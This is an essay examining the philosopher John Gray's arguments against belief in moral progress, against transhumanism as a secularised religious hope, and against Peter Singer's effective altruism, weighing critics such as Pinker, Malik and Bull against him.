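# John Gray on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Artificial Intelligence

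## Does humanity make progress? Gray's central claim and his critics

John Gray (born 1948) is a British political philosopher who argues that human knowledge grows from one generation to the next while ethics and politics do not. He uses this contrast to argue at length against modern hopes of escaping the human condition. His targets include transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human biological limits, and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. On the same grounds, he doubts that artificial intelligence will rescue people from their own failings.

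Gray studied at Oxford, taught there and at Essex, and became professor of European thought at the London School of Economics. In the late 1970s and 1980s he supported the New Right, the free-market movement that brought Margaret Thatcher to power, and wrote an admiring study of its leading economist, Friedrich Hayek. He then broke with the movement, and the critic Richard King, in *Prophet of gloom*, counts him among the first to see that its free-market programme was as utopian as the state planning it set out to replace, as Gray argued in *False Dawn* (1998). He left the LSE in 2008, according to *'History goes on; human beings don't change very much'* (Reisz, 2009). Since then he has written for general readers, often in aphorisms, and has reviewed books for the *New Statesman*, including harsh reviews of several by his opponents.

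### Many goods and no single scale

Gray took value pluralism from Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas. It is the view that there are many real goods, that they conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. Justice and mercy conflict, for example, when a judge sentences offenders. If she gives every offender exactly the sentence the crime deserves, she shows no mercy, but letting some off out of pity falls short of justice. More information about the case will not resolve this, because she has to give up some of one good to get more of the other. Two sensible judges may settle on different balances between the two.

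Pluralism of this kind differs from relativism, the idea that each culture's standards are beyond outside criticism. In *An illusion with a future*, a 2004 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Gray holds that some goods and evils are common to the whole species. No way of life is best for everybody, he writes, "but some are bad for everyone." A pluralist can therefore say that a reign of terror is worse than the dull government before it. The problem arises when someone tries to combine all of a society's gains and losses into a single total.

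*Enlightenment's Wake* (1995) used this against the hope that all societies would converge on one universal civilisation governed by reason. Convergence would make sense if everyone who reasoned well ranked goods in the same way. If there is no such ranking, liberal democracy is one decent arrangement among several, with its own local history, and other societies need not be moving towards it. Gray later saw the same hope in the campaign for a global free market. An opponent can accept the pluralism and still reject the conclusion. Societies that rank the goods of life differently may all want fewer infant deaths and fewer bribed judges, and agreement on escaping the evils that Gray himself calls universal would be a fair part of what Enlightenment thinkers wanted.

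### The argument of *Straw Dogs*

*Straw Dogs* (2002) made Gray famous outside the universities. It is a book of aphorisms and short sections, so a reader has to assemble the argument. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Humans are animals, and evolution gives them no special destiny, any more than it gives one to whales or gorillas.
2. Human knowledge accumulates. Each generation of scientists starts from what the last one found.
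3. Knowledge serves whatever ends people happen to have. The same chemistry yields fertiliser and explosives.
4. Those ends conflict, because human needs conflict, and the needs change very little.
5. So growing knowledge makes people more powerful without making them more reasonable, and gains in ethics and politics, though real, can be lost.

In *An illusion with a future*, Gray argues that ethics does not accumulate as scientific knowledge does, because ethics and politics are practical skills for coping with conflict, which people must learn "afresh with each new generation." A physics student can start from Newton's results in a textbook but cannot take over a grandmother's self-restraint in the same way.

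Gray uses the word "progress" narrowly, to mean improvement that accumulates, so that each generation builds on the last and gains are not normally lost. In The Independent's *This week's big questions* he called it "cumulative, near-irreversible advance." In a 2023 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism* (Conversations with Tyler), Gray said "I've never argued that progress doesn't occur," and gave his own cataract surgery as an example. He also allowed that ethical and political progress happens, though in a much more fragile form. Gray does not dispute that abolishing slavery was an improvement, but he denies that later generations can take it for granted as they pursue further gains.

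Gray's usual example is torture. Civilised states had outlawed it, and most educated people thought the matter was settled. Then, after the attacks of September 2001, American officials wrote memos to justify it. On the eve of the Iraq war, Gray published a satire in the manner of Swift, proposing a universal right to torture, enforceable by regime change, with counselling for traumatised torturers. Readers took it seriously and were still sending protests years later. Gray is struck by how quickly the prohibition failed. Unlike anaesthesia, which has never gone out of use in this way, the ban on torture gave way within a few years in a rich liberal democracy, without any collapse of civilisation.

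The writer Kenan Malik (2009), who retold the story of the satire in his review of the collection *Gray's Anatomy*, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that widespread condemnation of American torture was itself a measure of moral progress, and that even Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, had never so far as he knew considered breaking people on the rack. Malik added that nobody would have abolished slavery or outlawed torture without first believing that people could change the world. Gray had anticipated that objection in 2004. He conceded that belief in progress has sometimes been a "benign" illusion, but argued that such hopes give way when people feel their vital needs threatened. That may well be true of emergencies, but it does not refute Malik's observation that a great many people condemned torture when it returned.

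Another objection concerns Gray's Darwinism. In *Straw Dogs*, he maintains that the human mind evolved to serve reproductive success and not truth. Malik (2002), in *From the Vaults*, pointed out that the theory of evolution is itself a product of such minds, so Gray has removed his own reason for believing it. This seems right, and it undermines the book's more extravagant remarks about reason, but Gray's case about progress does not depend on them. In the *Daedalus* essay, he accepts that scientific knowledge is real, arguing that people's growing power over nature makes scepticism about it pointless, and the five steps of his argument require no stronger assumption.

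*Heresies* (2004) collects *New Statesman* essays in which Gray applied the argument to the politics of the day. *The Silence of Animals* (2013) draws on novelists and memoirists who saw civilised life fall apart, including Joseph Conrad and Arthur Koestler, and recommends contemplating the world without asking it for meaning. Gray had always treated scientific progress as a fact and human progress as a myth. King thinks the later book undermines this contrast, on which *Straw Dogs* depended, because Gray now describes both science and myth as "makeshifts", shelters that people put up against a world they cannot know.

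King also argues that creatures rational enough to do science can presumably apply some of that reason to their own arrangements. "Human beings may not develop but human institutions do," he writes, though he adds that no such development is irreversible. This is a better reply than it may look, because it addresses the claim about skills that each generation must relearn. A court of appeal or a written constitution, like a textbook, preserves some of what earlier people learned, and it lets people of ordinary virtue behave better than they would without it. The blurring counts against one book more than against Gray's position, since he drew the old contrast again in 2023.

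### The dispute with Steven Pinker

The fullest evidence against Gray comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that violence has declined over the long run of history. His most contested evidence is the "Long Peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945. In a 2015 reply to Gray in the *Guardian*, Pinker wrote that the worldwide rate of battle deaths per head had fallen to less than a tenth of its Second World War peak by the time of the Korean war, and by a further factor of a hundred by the mid-2000s. The wars in Iraq and Syria had raised the rate again, but it remained far below the level of earlier decades. He argued that the fall was so steep that it would still be there even if the estimates were off by 250%. He also compared the 8,500,000 battle deaths of the First World War with the 5,000 deaths until then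 in the fighting in eastern Ukraine, a difference of 8,495,000 lives.

Pinker uses the figures to apply a simple test of progress. Everyone agrees, he says, that life is better than death and health better than sickness, so if measurements show such goods increasing over time, that is progress. Value pluralism is no obstacle to this test as long as each good is measured separately.

In *Unenlightened thinking*, a review of Pinker's next book on the subject, Gray (2018) replied that the figures "settle nothing", because everything depends on what goes into them. He asked whether a calculation that finds freedom increasing includes the millions in American prisons, and whether one that finds people kinder to animals includes factory farming. These are good objections to any single verdict on freedom or cruelty, but weaker objections to the figures on war, because those count deaths.

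Gray's best-documented objection to Pinker on war is in *Delusions of peace* (2011), which argues that the rich countries did not stop fighting but exported their conflicts, as they exported their pollution, to Korea, Angola, Guatemala, Afghanistan and many other places. This has force as a judgement on who was responsible for the killing. John Horgan, writing in Scientific American (*Steven Pinker, John Gray and the End of War*), called Gray's denial of progress absurd but agreed with him that Pinker plays down the violence of modern western powers. The argument fails, however, as an objection to Pinker's numbers. His counts of battle deaths cover the whole world, so a war that moves from Europe to Angola stays in the total. Exporting wars might explain why Europe grew peaceful, but not why the global rate fell.

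In a 2015 *Guardian* essay, as Horgan reports it, Gray called the statistics "murky" and likened them to the obsidian mirrors in which Aztec soothsayers looked for the future. He also claimed that peace and freedom alternate with war and tyranny. Pinker answered that anyone who uses the words "more" or "less" is making a claim about numbers and should look at them. Gray had also cited the belief that civilians now make up nine in ten war deaths, up from one in ten, which Pinker traced to an old counting error. Pinker accused Gray of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a long run of red makes black more likely. Wars start at random, he said, "though with a probability that can change over time."

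On the real issue, whether that probability has changed, Gray appeals to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the writer on risk, who in Gray's view "demolished" Pinker's statistics. In a 2016 paper, Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo studied the wars of roughly the last two thousand years and found that their sizes follow a fat-tailed distribution, which means that a handful of enormous wars account for most of the deaths. On Pinker's own figures, the First World War equals 1,700 wars the size of the one in eastern Ukraine in 2015. A period may lack a giant war by chance, and an average taken over such a period will be far too low.

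Seventy years without a major war could easily be due to chance. Suppose that wars killing tens of millions break out at random, at a constant average rate of one per century. The probability of seventy years without one is then e^(−70/100), or about 0.50, so such a peace would be about as likely as not even if humanity had become no more peaceful. It would take around three hundred years without such a war to bring that probability down to 5%, the usual threshold at which statisticians begin to doubt that luck is the explanation.

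"Demolished" is still too strong. The argument shows that the Long Peace is weak evidence of a safer world, not that the world is as dangerous as ever. It is also awkward for Gray, because if giant wars arrive at random, history has no rhythm of peace and war, and no catastrophe is due.

Events since 2015 have helped Gray more than the statistics do. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, one of the sources behind Pinker's graphs, counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, also a record. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026), up from 187,000 in 2024 (OPB, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, 2026). Deaths from the deliberate killing of civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500, an increase that Rustad, in *Conflict trends* (2026),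 attributes to the war in Sudan. The war between Russia and Ukraine, which Pinker had used as an example of a small war, had become the deadliest in the world, with at least 94,700 deaths, about 62% of all battle deaths.

The rate of battle deaths remains far below that of the world wars, however. Those percentages imply some 150,000 battle deaths in 2025, or about two per 100,000 people. The First World War killed 8.5 million over four years, when the world population was under two billion, which is more than 100 per 100,000 people a year. Still, a good part of the fall that Pinker celebrated in the mid-2000s has reversed. Anyone who thought the fall was permanent was wrong, but Pinker had said it could reverse.

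### Does it follow that there is no progress?

Malik has complained that Gray misrepresented him. In 2014 Gray reviewed Malik's history of ethics, *The Quest for a Moral Compass*, and accused him of airbrushing out the ugly side of rationalism. Malik's reply, *Ignorance, Dishonesty and John Gray*, cites the pages where the book discusses Aristotle's defence of slavery and says outright that Darwin and Huxley took racial hierarchies as natural. The reply is damaging to Gray, but it concerns only his review of a single book.

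*Liberal portions of blame*, a humanist's article in Times Higher Education, argues more broadly that few liberal humanists believe human life is perfectible, and few would deny that gains can be reversed. Pinker fits this description, since Gray's own 2011 review reports him as holding that nothing in the decline of violence is inevitable and that great powers could fight again. But Gray told Reisz that a believer in progress expects an "all-but-irreversible advance" in ethics and politics, like the advance of knowledge. Some nineteenth-century prophets of science did expect this, but it is much harder to attribute that belief to the people Gray reviews.

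The fact that gains can be lost shows only that progress is not guaranteed. Savings can be lost too, yet people still grow richer by saving. To show that there is no progress even in his own narrow sense, Gray needs the stronger claim that moral and political gains are normally lost, about as fast as people make them. The return of torture is a single case, so it cannot establish a rate. The abolition of legal slavery is evidence against the claim. Gray replies that millions of people are still enslaved, which is true, but no state today recognises one person as the legal property of another, and many did 250 years ago.

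Gray has also made his own contrast between science and ethics harder to draw. In the Cowen interview, he said that scientific and technological progress can be reversed too, and that whole bodies of skill and knowledge have disappeared over three thousand years. Since he still counts science as progressive, reversibility alone cannot disqualify ethics. The difference has to be how often and how easily gains are lost.

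Gray does have an argument about how often progress is reversed. Cowen told him that South Korea was as poor as Central Africa in 1960 and is now a very pleasant country. Gray answered that history is full of fifty-year stretches in which life got much better before a war or a pestilence wiped out the gains, and that economists and social theorists generalise from the last three hundred years, a very small sample. This is the right kind of evidence, but the older centuries may be a poor guide to the present one, since Gray himself says that the growth of knowledge, once intermittent, is now continuous and accelerating. He also doesn't say when he expects the next reversal. Cowen asked why, if the long boom was nearly over, he did not bet against the stock market. Gray said that markets can rise through disasters and that he found investing boring. Both are sensible reasons for staying out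 of the market, but they leave it unclear how long conditions would have to stay good before he counted that against his view.

Gray's argument holds up best on power. Better science does not by itself make its users kinder, and it makes their mistakes more damaging. A single nuclear exchange could undo in an afternoon the seventy years of improvement shown in Pinker's graphs, even if such exchanges had become much less likely. This falls well short of showing that progress is an illusion, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects more knowledge or technical power alone to make people better.

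## Is transhumanism a religion without God?

Transhumanists can accept most of what Gray writes about ethics and politics, because their main hope, that people will stop ageing and dying, does not require anyone to become wiser or kinder. The case for this starts from things nearly everyone believes. Ageing brings pain, blindness and dementia, and death takes away whatever a person still wanted to do. Doctors fight both every day, and nobody accuses a surgeon who saves an eight-year-old of meddling with the human condition. If it is also good to save someone at eighty, it is hard to name an age at which rescue stops being good. The BMJ's *Book Review* (2011) notes that some bioethicists go further, holding that the duty to save a child drowning in a pond extends to a duty to pursue research that would let as many people as possible put off death for as long as possible. No known law of nature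 fixes the length of a human life. The body is a material thing that breaks down in particular ways, and people may learn to repair it.

Some transhumanists hope to slow or reverse the damage of ageing. Others arrange to have their corpses frozen for later revival (cryonics) or hope to upload the contents of the brain to a computer. In his "Letter to Mother Nature", Max More, a philosopher in the movement, rejects the tyranny of ageing and looks forward to life outside "carbon-based biological forms". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Google hired in 2012 as a director of engineering, has written that technology will let the human species "change the nature of mortality" (quoted in O'Gieblyn, *God in the Machine*, 2017). Gray replies that they have all adopted a religious hope without noticing it.

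### The end of history, with and without God

Gray made this diagnosis in general form in *Black Mass* (2007), which begins, "Modern politics is a chapter in the history of religion." Jesus and his followers, Gray writes, expected an End-Time in which sickness, death, hunger and war would cease after a final battle with evil. Later Christian thinkers treated this as a metaphor for spiritual change, but medieval mass movements repeatedly revived it as a literal hope. The hope survived when Christianity weakened. The Jacobins and the Bolsheviks detested the churches, yet they too believed that one great upheaval, brought about by humans rather than God, would leave the crimes of the past behind. Gray extends the diagnosis to the American neoconservatives who expected the whole world to become democratic, and even to liberals who believe in slow improvement. He thinks all these beliefs are myths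 that answer a need for meaning, not scientific hypotheses.

Following Isaiah Berlin, Gray defines utopianism as "the pursuit of a condition of harmony" (quoted in *John Gray's Black Mass*, The Hedgehog Review, 2008). This definition connects the history to his pluralism, because if real goods conflict, no upheaval can bring harmony, whoever carries it out.

Transhumanism fits the pattern better than most of the political movements in the book. It promises an end to sickness and death. In Kurzweil's version, this happens suddenly with the Singularity, his name for an explosion of knowledge caused by intelligent machines.

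### Three attempts to defeat death

In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), Gray tries to show how the inheritance shaped particular lives. The book opens on 16 January 1874, when Charles Darwin attended a séance at his brother's house in London, along with George Eliot and the scientist Francis Galton. Darwin found it "hot and tiring" and left early, but many of his contemporaries remained interested in séances for the next forty years. Darwin had given them reason to think that humans were animals and that nothing of a person outlived the body. Some who could no longer believe in God looked for evidence that something did. They "looked to science for salvation from science," as Gray puts it in a line Jeffrey Smith quotes in First Things' *Dreams of Heaven*. Their leading figure was Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge moral philosopher who feared that duty made no sense in a godless universe.

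Sidgwick and his friends founded the Society for Psychical Research, which exposed many fraudulent mediums. The investigators needed a test that a medium could not pass by fraud or by drawing on her own memory. Several of them promised to send messages after they died. Women in different places, who were not supposed to know one another's work, then produced "automatic writing", letting the pen move without conscious control. A fragment from one writer might mean little alone, but if it fitted a fragment from another, the investigators inferred that one dead person's mind had planned both. They called such matches "cross-correspondences" and collected thousands of pages.

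Gray argues that the matches were weak evidence because the writers and interpreters had read the same books, and many had known the dead people concerned, so similar allusions were bound to turn up. As a rough illustration, two people who each pick a hundred allusions at random from a common stock of two thousand will share about five by chance (100 × 100 / 2,000). The investigators also decided after the event what counted as a match, which would raise the number well above that. Grief made people readier to believe. According to Tenner, in *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, a man and a woman of the circle, both married to other people, even had a son whom the spirits had supposedly planned as a messiah. Nobody told the boy, who became a Guards officer, a spy and finally a Catholic monk.

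Transhumanism's religious ancestry is easiest to document in Russia. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Orthodox mystic, taught that humanity should use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived and settle them in space. His ideas fed cosmism, a movement whose 1920 manifesto carried the slogan "Dead of the world, unite!", as Gray (2017) recounts in *Dear Google, please solve death*. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was a cosmist. Fedorov also influenced the "God-builders", revolutionary intellectuals who wanted to turn humanity into a god and abolish death. They included the novelist Maxim Gorky and Anatoly Lunacharsky, later the Soviet commissar for education and culture.

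When Lenin died in 1924, Leonid Krasin, a God-builder who had served as trade minister, set up the Immortalization Commission of Gray's book title to plan Lenin's mausoleum. Krasin hoped that later science would revive the body, so he tried to preserve it by refrigeration. The freezing failed, the corpse began to decay, and the authorities had it embalmed. Jones (2011) reports in *Human Quest For Immortality*, an interview with Gray, that Lenin and Stalin both scoffed at the God-builders' aims.

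That detail weakens the darkest claim in the book. Tenner reads Gray as arguing that the dream of remaking humanity to overcome death helped inspire Soviet mass murder. A hostile reviewer in New Humanist objected that blaming the gulag on the esoteric interests of a few officials is as "risible" as blaming the First World War on Arthur Conan Doyle's séances. The reviewer has the stronger argument, because the men who ordered the killings did not share the dream and had many other motives. Jones makes a weaker claim, that the God-builders' hopes merely accompanied a willingness to treat living people as material for a better species. This is believable, but it makes the quest for immortality more a symptom of Bolshevik ruthlessness than a cause.

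Gray discusses Kurzweil and the cryonicists in the short last part. He told Jones that their hope revives the earlier one of using science to conquer death and so "escape the world that science had revealed." In his view, all three groups turned to science to escape the condition Darwin had revealed, that humans are mortal animals with no special destiny.

The BMJ's reviewer thought that Gray had mistaken a handful of eccentrics for a movement. In the reviewer's view, the English chapter has six or seven main characters, none of whose experiments was scientific, and the whole book shows only that "people sometimes do silly things." The reviewer conceded that the idea of the Singularity as a secular form of salvation might have some merit, but thought Gray left it "woefully underargued". These criticisms are fair, and Gray's comparison also links two different kinds of claim. The psychical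 researchers believed that the dead had already survived, which they tested and failed to support, whereas Kurzweil predicts that engineers will one day build something. Sidgwick's failure to hear from the dead is therefore not evidence about whether anyone can repair an ageing cell.

### Puppets, Gnostics and thinking machines

In *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015), Gray looks further back, to the Gnostics, ancient religious sects who believed that a lesser, blundering god had made the material world, that human souls were trapped in it, and that special knowledge could free them. He comes to them through Heinrich von Kleist's 1810 essay on puppet theatre, in which a dancer maintains that marionettes move more gracefully than people because they have no self-consciousness. Cave's *Nothing New under the Sun* retells another story from the essay, about a fencing bear that parries every real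 thrust and ignores every feint while the expert swordsman facing it breaks into a sweat. Kleist's dancer suggests that perfect grace belongs either to a puppet that knows nothing or to a god who knows everything.

Gray thinks modern people believe science has shown them to be machines, yet also expect it to give them godlike freedom. On this reading, mind uploading is a version of the Gnostic soul's escape from the prison of the body. Gray prefers to live with inner conflict, which he argues is what makes people human, and he sees the attempt to escape it as another form of the search for harmony.

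Gray allows that machines may come to think, since matter has already produced thought once, in animals. Publishers Weekly's *The Soul of the Marionette* reports his view that thinking machines could lead to "human redundancy." But he does not expect them to bring liberation. Flavorwire's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Freer Than Us?* quotes a passage in which he describes their makers as "flawed, intermittently lucid animals," and he thinks the machines will be no freer than those makers.

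Gray uses the Gnostic label loosely. David Bromwich pointed out in The New York Review of Books that Gray counts people as Gnostics if they deny free will because they think science can explain human beings completely, although Gray himself is sceptical of free will. The label also misdescribes uploading. In *Dear Google*, Gray says that transhumanists take people to be sparks of consciousness that can detach themselves from flesh, an idea at odds with materialism. Most defenders of uploading would say that a mind is a pattern in matter, which other matter could carry, as a vinyl record and a hard disk can carry the same song. They may be wrong, and a copy of a mind may not be the person copied. Still, Gnostics wanted to leave matter behind, whereas the demonstrators who stood outside Google in 2014 with placards asking it to solve death wanted a better physical form. Gray is right that some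 of the people he describes share the Gnostics' disgust with the ageing body.

*Seven Types of Atheism* (2018) classes transhumanism under Gray's third type, a religious faith in science. The contents page lists it as "techno-monotheism", at the end of a chapter that also covers mesmerism and scientific racism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, appears there as an example of an old confusion. According to an article in The Humanist, also titled *Seven Types of Atheism*, Gray objects that thinkers like Huxley mistook evolution for progress. Natural selection keeps whatever reproduces and has no direction, so nobody can cite it in support of a higher humanity. This is a good objection to Huxley but not to More, who agrees that evolution has no aim. More wants people to take over for that reason, and in his letter he refuses to go on submitting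 to "blind evolution".

### Does the ancestry matter?

Even if transhumanism descends from Christian and Gnostic hopes, as Gray claims, that history would not by itself show that it is unfounded. Malcolm Bull, reviewing *Black Mass* in the London Review of Books, noted that the book claims both that the idea of progress came out of apocalyptic religion and that all theories of progress are unfounded. Gray writes as though the first claim established the second, but gives no argument for the step. Bull replied that much of the vocabulary of modern scholarship has religious precursors, including "canon", "sovereignty", "creation" and "pluralism", and nobody stops using it on that account. Gray is himself a pluralist, so rejecting ideas because of their religious origins would also count against his own position.

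Gray has since given a better counterexample himself. *The new age of magical thinking* (2024), his review of *Magus*, Anthony Grafton's history of Renaissance magicians, argues that modern science grew out of magic and quotes John Maynard Keynes's description of Newton as the last of the magicians. Yet Gray does not conclude that the theory of gravity is magic. He writes in the same essay that anyone who questions scientific progress "denies reality." If physics can outgrow its origins by passing tests, a programme to defeat ageing can do the same.

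The history is disputed too. Bull accuses Gray of ignoring the best-known debate about whether belief in progress comes from Christianity. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that this belief is Christian hope for the future in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied that Christians awaited an event that would break into history from outside, while believers in progress extend a trend they can already see. He thought the idea of progress more likely came from astronomy, where researchers need observations made over centuries and so must build on the work of earlier generations. Transhumanists fall on both sides of Blumenberg's distinction. The Singularity would break into history, like the Christian End-Time. But a laboratory that hopes to add ten healthy years to the average life, and then ten more, is extending a trend, so Gray's account of transhumanism's religious origins hardly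 applies to it.

Transhumanism's religious ancestry can still affect how much we should trust its predictions. People who badly want something to happen are poor judges of how soon it will, and many people have wanted to live for ever. If Kurzweil's confidence is the only evidence for his timetable, Gray's history is a reason to discount the timetable, but any data Kurzweil offers have to be judged on their merits.

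### Who would decide?

Gray also has arguments that don't depend on the comparison with religion. In *Dear Google*, he describes a conversation with some cryonicists in California in the 1980s, who told him that science would need a century or so to revive a frozen body. He asked them to think about the previous hundred years or so, which had included a civil war, two world wars and the Depression, but they looked at him blankly. His point was that they had no reason to expect the storage company, the power supply and the law protecting the bodies to all survive another such century.

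The arithmetic supports him. If there is a 1% chance each year that storage ends, a body has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99^100). At 3% a year, the chance falls to about 5%. A cryonicist can reply that even 5% is better than the zero chance that burial offers. If revival is possible at all, cryonics is a sensible gamble for someone who is dying and has money to spare, but it is far from conquering death.

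In another argument, Smith reports, Gray follows David Hume in treating a person as a changing bundle of experiences with nothing permanent underneath. Anyone who survived death would soon become unrecognisable, so it is unclear why we should care about that stranger now. Smith objects that the divided lives Gray describes, of secret agents and of Victorians who hid their sexuality, reflect the societies those people lived in and show nothing universal about the self. A simpler objection is that Hume's account applies to next year as much as to an afterlife, and people who accept it still look after their future health.

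His most serious argument is about power. In a *New Statesman* review of *Homo Deus* (2016), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Gray objected to the claim that humanity is about to upgrade itself into a god. He replied that humanity cannot do anything, because it is not an agent. Only particular people and groups can act, and they have different ideas of what a higher human being would be. He predicted that governments and big corporations would create the new species, that criminal cartels, terrorists and cults would use whatever they could get hold of, and that in time some of the creatures would break free and redesign themselves. The result would be "a process of drift, with no direction or endpoint." He returned to the question in the *Magus* review, asking who decides what humanity's faults are if transhumanists mean to remove them. Stalin might have listed compassion for wounded soldiers.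 Gray concludes that the power of humankind over nature is really "the power of some human beings over others."

The literary critic Alan Jacobs welcomed Gray's review of Harari in *The New Atlantis* and said it reminded him of C. S. Lewis. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis imagined "Conditioners", planners who could decide what later generations would be like. Jacobs remarks that futurists always picture themselves among the Conditioners. He credits Gray with raising the possibility that the Conditioners might disagree and fight one another, which Lewis had not explored in that book. Gray recommends reading Homer for a picture of that world.

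This argument applies value pluralism, and it is much harder to dismiss than the genealogy. But the question "who decides?" is a strong objection to redesigning human nature and only a weak one to treating the diseases of old age. People disagree about how tall, aggressive, obedient or religious human beings should be, and a state that could engineer these traits would choose what suited it. Gray believes, however, that some evils are common to the whole species, and he told Jones that dentistry was real progress because it rid people of toothache. Dementia is a similar case, because almost everyone agrees that losing their memory is worse than keeping it.

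A transhumanist could add that people manage to regulate dangerous things without any single agent called humanity. Bull uses the example of the rule of the road, which benefits everyone when all drivers keep to the same side. That rule lasts because nobody gains by breaking it. But a government that bred fearless soldiers while its rivals kept a ban might gain a great deal, and agreements tend to break when one side can gain by cheating. Gray's pessimism seems justified here, at least until someone describes an enforcement scheme that rivals would have reason to obey.

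Gray has conceded more about longevity than his reputation suggests. In the *Magus* review, he writes that there is "no preordained limit" to the power of science to overcome biological frailty. "Death may be indefinitely delayed, at least for a few," he says, though wars, revolutions and social collapse could still kill anyone. These dangers rule out immortality but not very long lives. In rich countries, roughly one young adult in a thousand dies each year. If people stopped ageing and their risk stayed at that level, they would live about a thousand years on average. If a catastrophe also killed one person in ten every century, a much higher share than the Second World War killed, the average would still be nearly five hundred years, which most transhumanists would accept.

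They should worry more about the words "for a few". In *Dear Google*, Gray jokes about uploaded billionaires who find themselves sharing eternity with an immortal Donald Trump. The joke has a serious point, because until now every tyrant has died, and the worst of Stalin's terror ended with him in 1953. If a treatment for ageing goes first to those who can pay for it or seize it, some of them will be tyrants whose subjects were waiting for them to die.

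## Can doing good be calculated? Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how a person can do the most good. For example, it would compare funding a treatment that delayed death for the rich with spending the same money on much cheaper ways of saving the lives of the poor. Gray thinks the movement rests on a mistake about what ethics is. He mainly criticizes the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, whose early work inspired the movement and whose book *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) describes it.

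Singer's case begins with a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins an expensive pair of shoes. In 1972 Singer argued that affluent people are in much the same position towards children dying of poverty abroad, whom they could save without giving up anything nearly as important. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, concedes that saving a life costs more than a pair of shoes, since later research put the figure at around $3,000. He adds that most people would think it wrong to let someone die even to save a much larger sum.

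For decades, philosophy teachers tended to assign the article as a puzzle and ask students to find the error. Then Toby Ord, an Oxford graduate student, worked out that his donations over a career could prevent 80,000 people from going blind. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can to persuade others to donate, with help from a fellow student, William MacAskill. Some members took highly paid jobs to give more away, which they called "earning to give".

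### A museum wing or a thousand people's sight

Gray reviewed Singer's book for The New York Review of Books in May 2015, under the title "How & How Not to Be Good". He attacks an example in which a donor can give $100,000 either towards a new wing for an art museum or to cure blindness in poor countries. The wing costs $50 million, and a million people a year will enjoy it for fifty years, which makes 50 million visits. The donor pays for one five-hundredth of the wing, so can claim credit for 100,000 of those visits. Curing blindness costs $100 a person, so the same gift would cure 1,000 people. Curing one person therefore costs as much as improving a hundred museum visits.

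The division alone doesn't show which is worth more. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development* (2013), Singer suggested imagining that one in every hundred people who see the new wing will go blind for fifteen years. He said he would stay at home, even if the chance were one in a thousand, and would seriously consider going only if it were one in millions. A visit costs a dollar, so someone with those preferences should choose the charity even if each cure cost several hundred thousand dollars. The estimates could therefore be very wrong without changing the conclusion.

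Gray describes the calculation but not the test. A pluralist might object that the test treats art purely as enjoyment, when people also value a great collection for its own sake or for what it means to a city. The test also concerns what one person would risk for his own pleasure, whereas the donor has to choose between different people. These objections make the comparison less precise, but they hardly reverse it. People can often rank particular amounts of two goods even without a single scale for all goods. For example, a judge doesn't need a formula for balancing justice and mercy to know that life imprisonment is too harsh a sentence for stealing an apple.

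Gray writes only that there may be no single right answer in "some cases". Singer agrees that some choices are much harder, such as between tackling blindness and tackling climate change, but he attributes much of the difficulty to uncertain facts. A pluralist would expect some disagreement to remain even if the facts were known, and this seems right for a choice between, say, a school and a clinic.

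Gray also fears a world in which relieving suffering always comes before aesthetic pleasure, which he thinks would be hardly worth living in. But Singer is calculating how best to donate the next $100,000, not proposing to abolish museums. As charities treated the cases of blindness that were cheapest to cure, the cost of curing the rest would rise, and the museum might eventually become the better choice. In Boston Review's *The logic of effective altruism* (2015), Singer added that he was not telling New York's great museums to spend their own funds on the poor, because the museums had a different purpose.

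### Why maximise?

Gray's broadest complaint is that Singer never shows why anyone should maximise value. Utilitarians hold that we should bring about as much good as possible, counting everyone's good equally. Gray replies that most people live by other standards. They meet their obligations to those who depend on them, try to acquire virtues and refuse to do certain things at all. When these conflict, they look for a balance. If Singer is right, nearly everyone who ever lived has been irrational, yet he leaves the claim "hanging in midair".

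Gray relies mainly on Henry Sidgwick, the psychical researcher, whom both he and Singer admire as a moral philosopher. Sidgwick thought it self-evident both that each person should pursue his own good and that he should aim at the good of all, giving his own no special weight. Under the first principle, someone with $3,000 to spare may have to keep it, and under the second, give it away. Sidgwick could find no rational way to choose between the two, a problem he called "the dualism of practical reason". They would always agree only if the universe had a moral order that rewarded benevolence, and he had lost the faith that would have assured him of one.

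Gray calls it "disingenuous" that Singer's book quotes Sidgwick on benevolence but omits the rival principle. That seems unfair, since, as Gray acknowledges in a footnote, Singer had openly discussed the conflict the year before in *The Point of View of the Universe*, written with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to resolve the conflict by arguing that evolution explains why self-interest strikes us as so reasonable, which gives us grounds to distrust it, whereas universal benevolence is an insight of reason that did not come from evolution.

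This argument is risky because evolution also made people care about their relatives and allies, and universal benevolence may just extend that feeling to more people. Evolved beliefs can also be true, such as the belief that a falling rock is dangerous. Gray is probably right on this point, but it helps his case less than he supposes. Sidgwick's problem counts against the claim that reason requires altruism, but if self-interest and benevolence are equally rational, a woman who gives away half her income is as reasonable as one who keeps it all.

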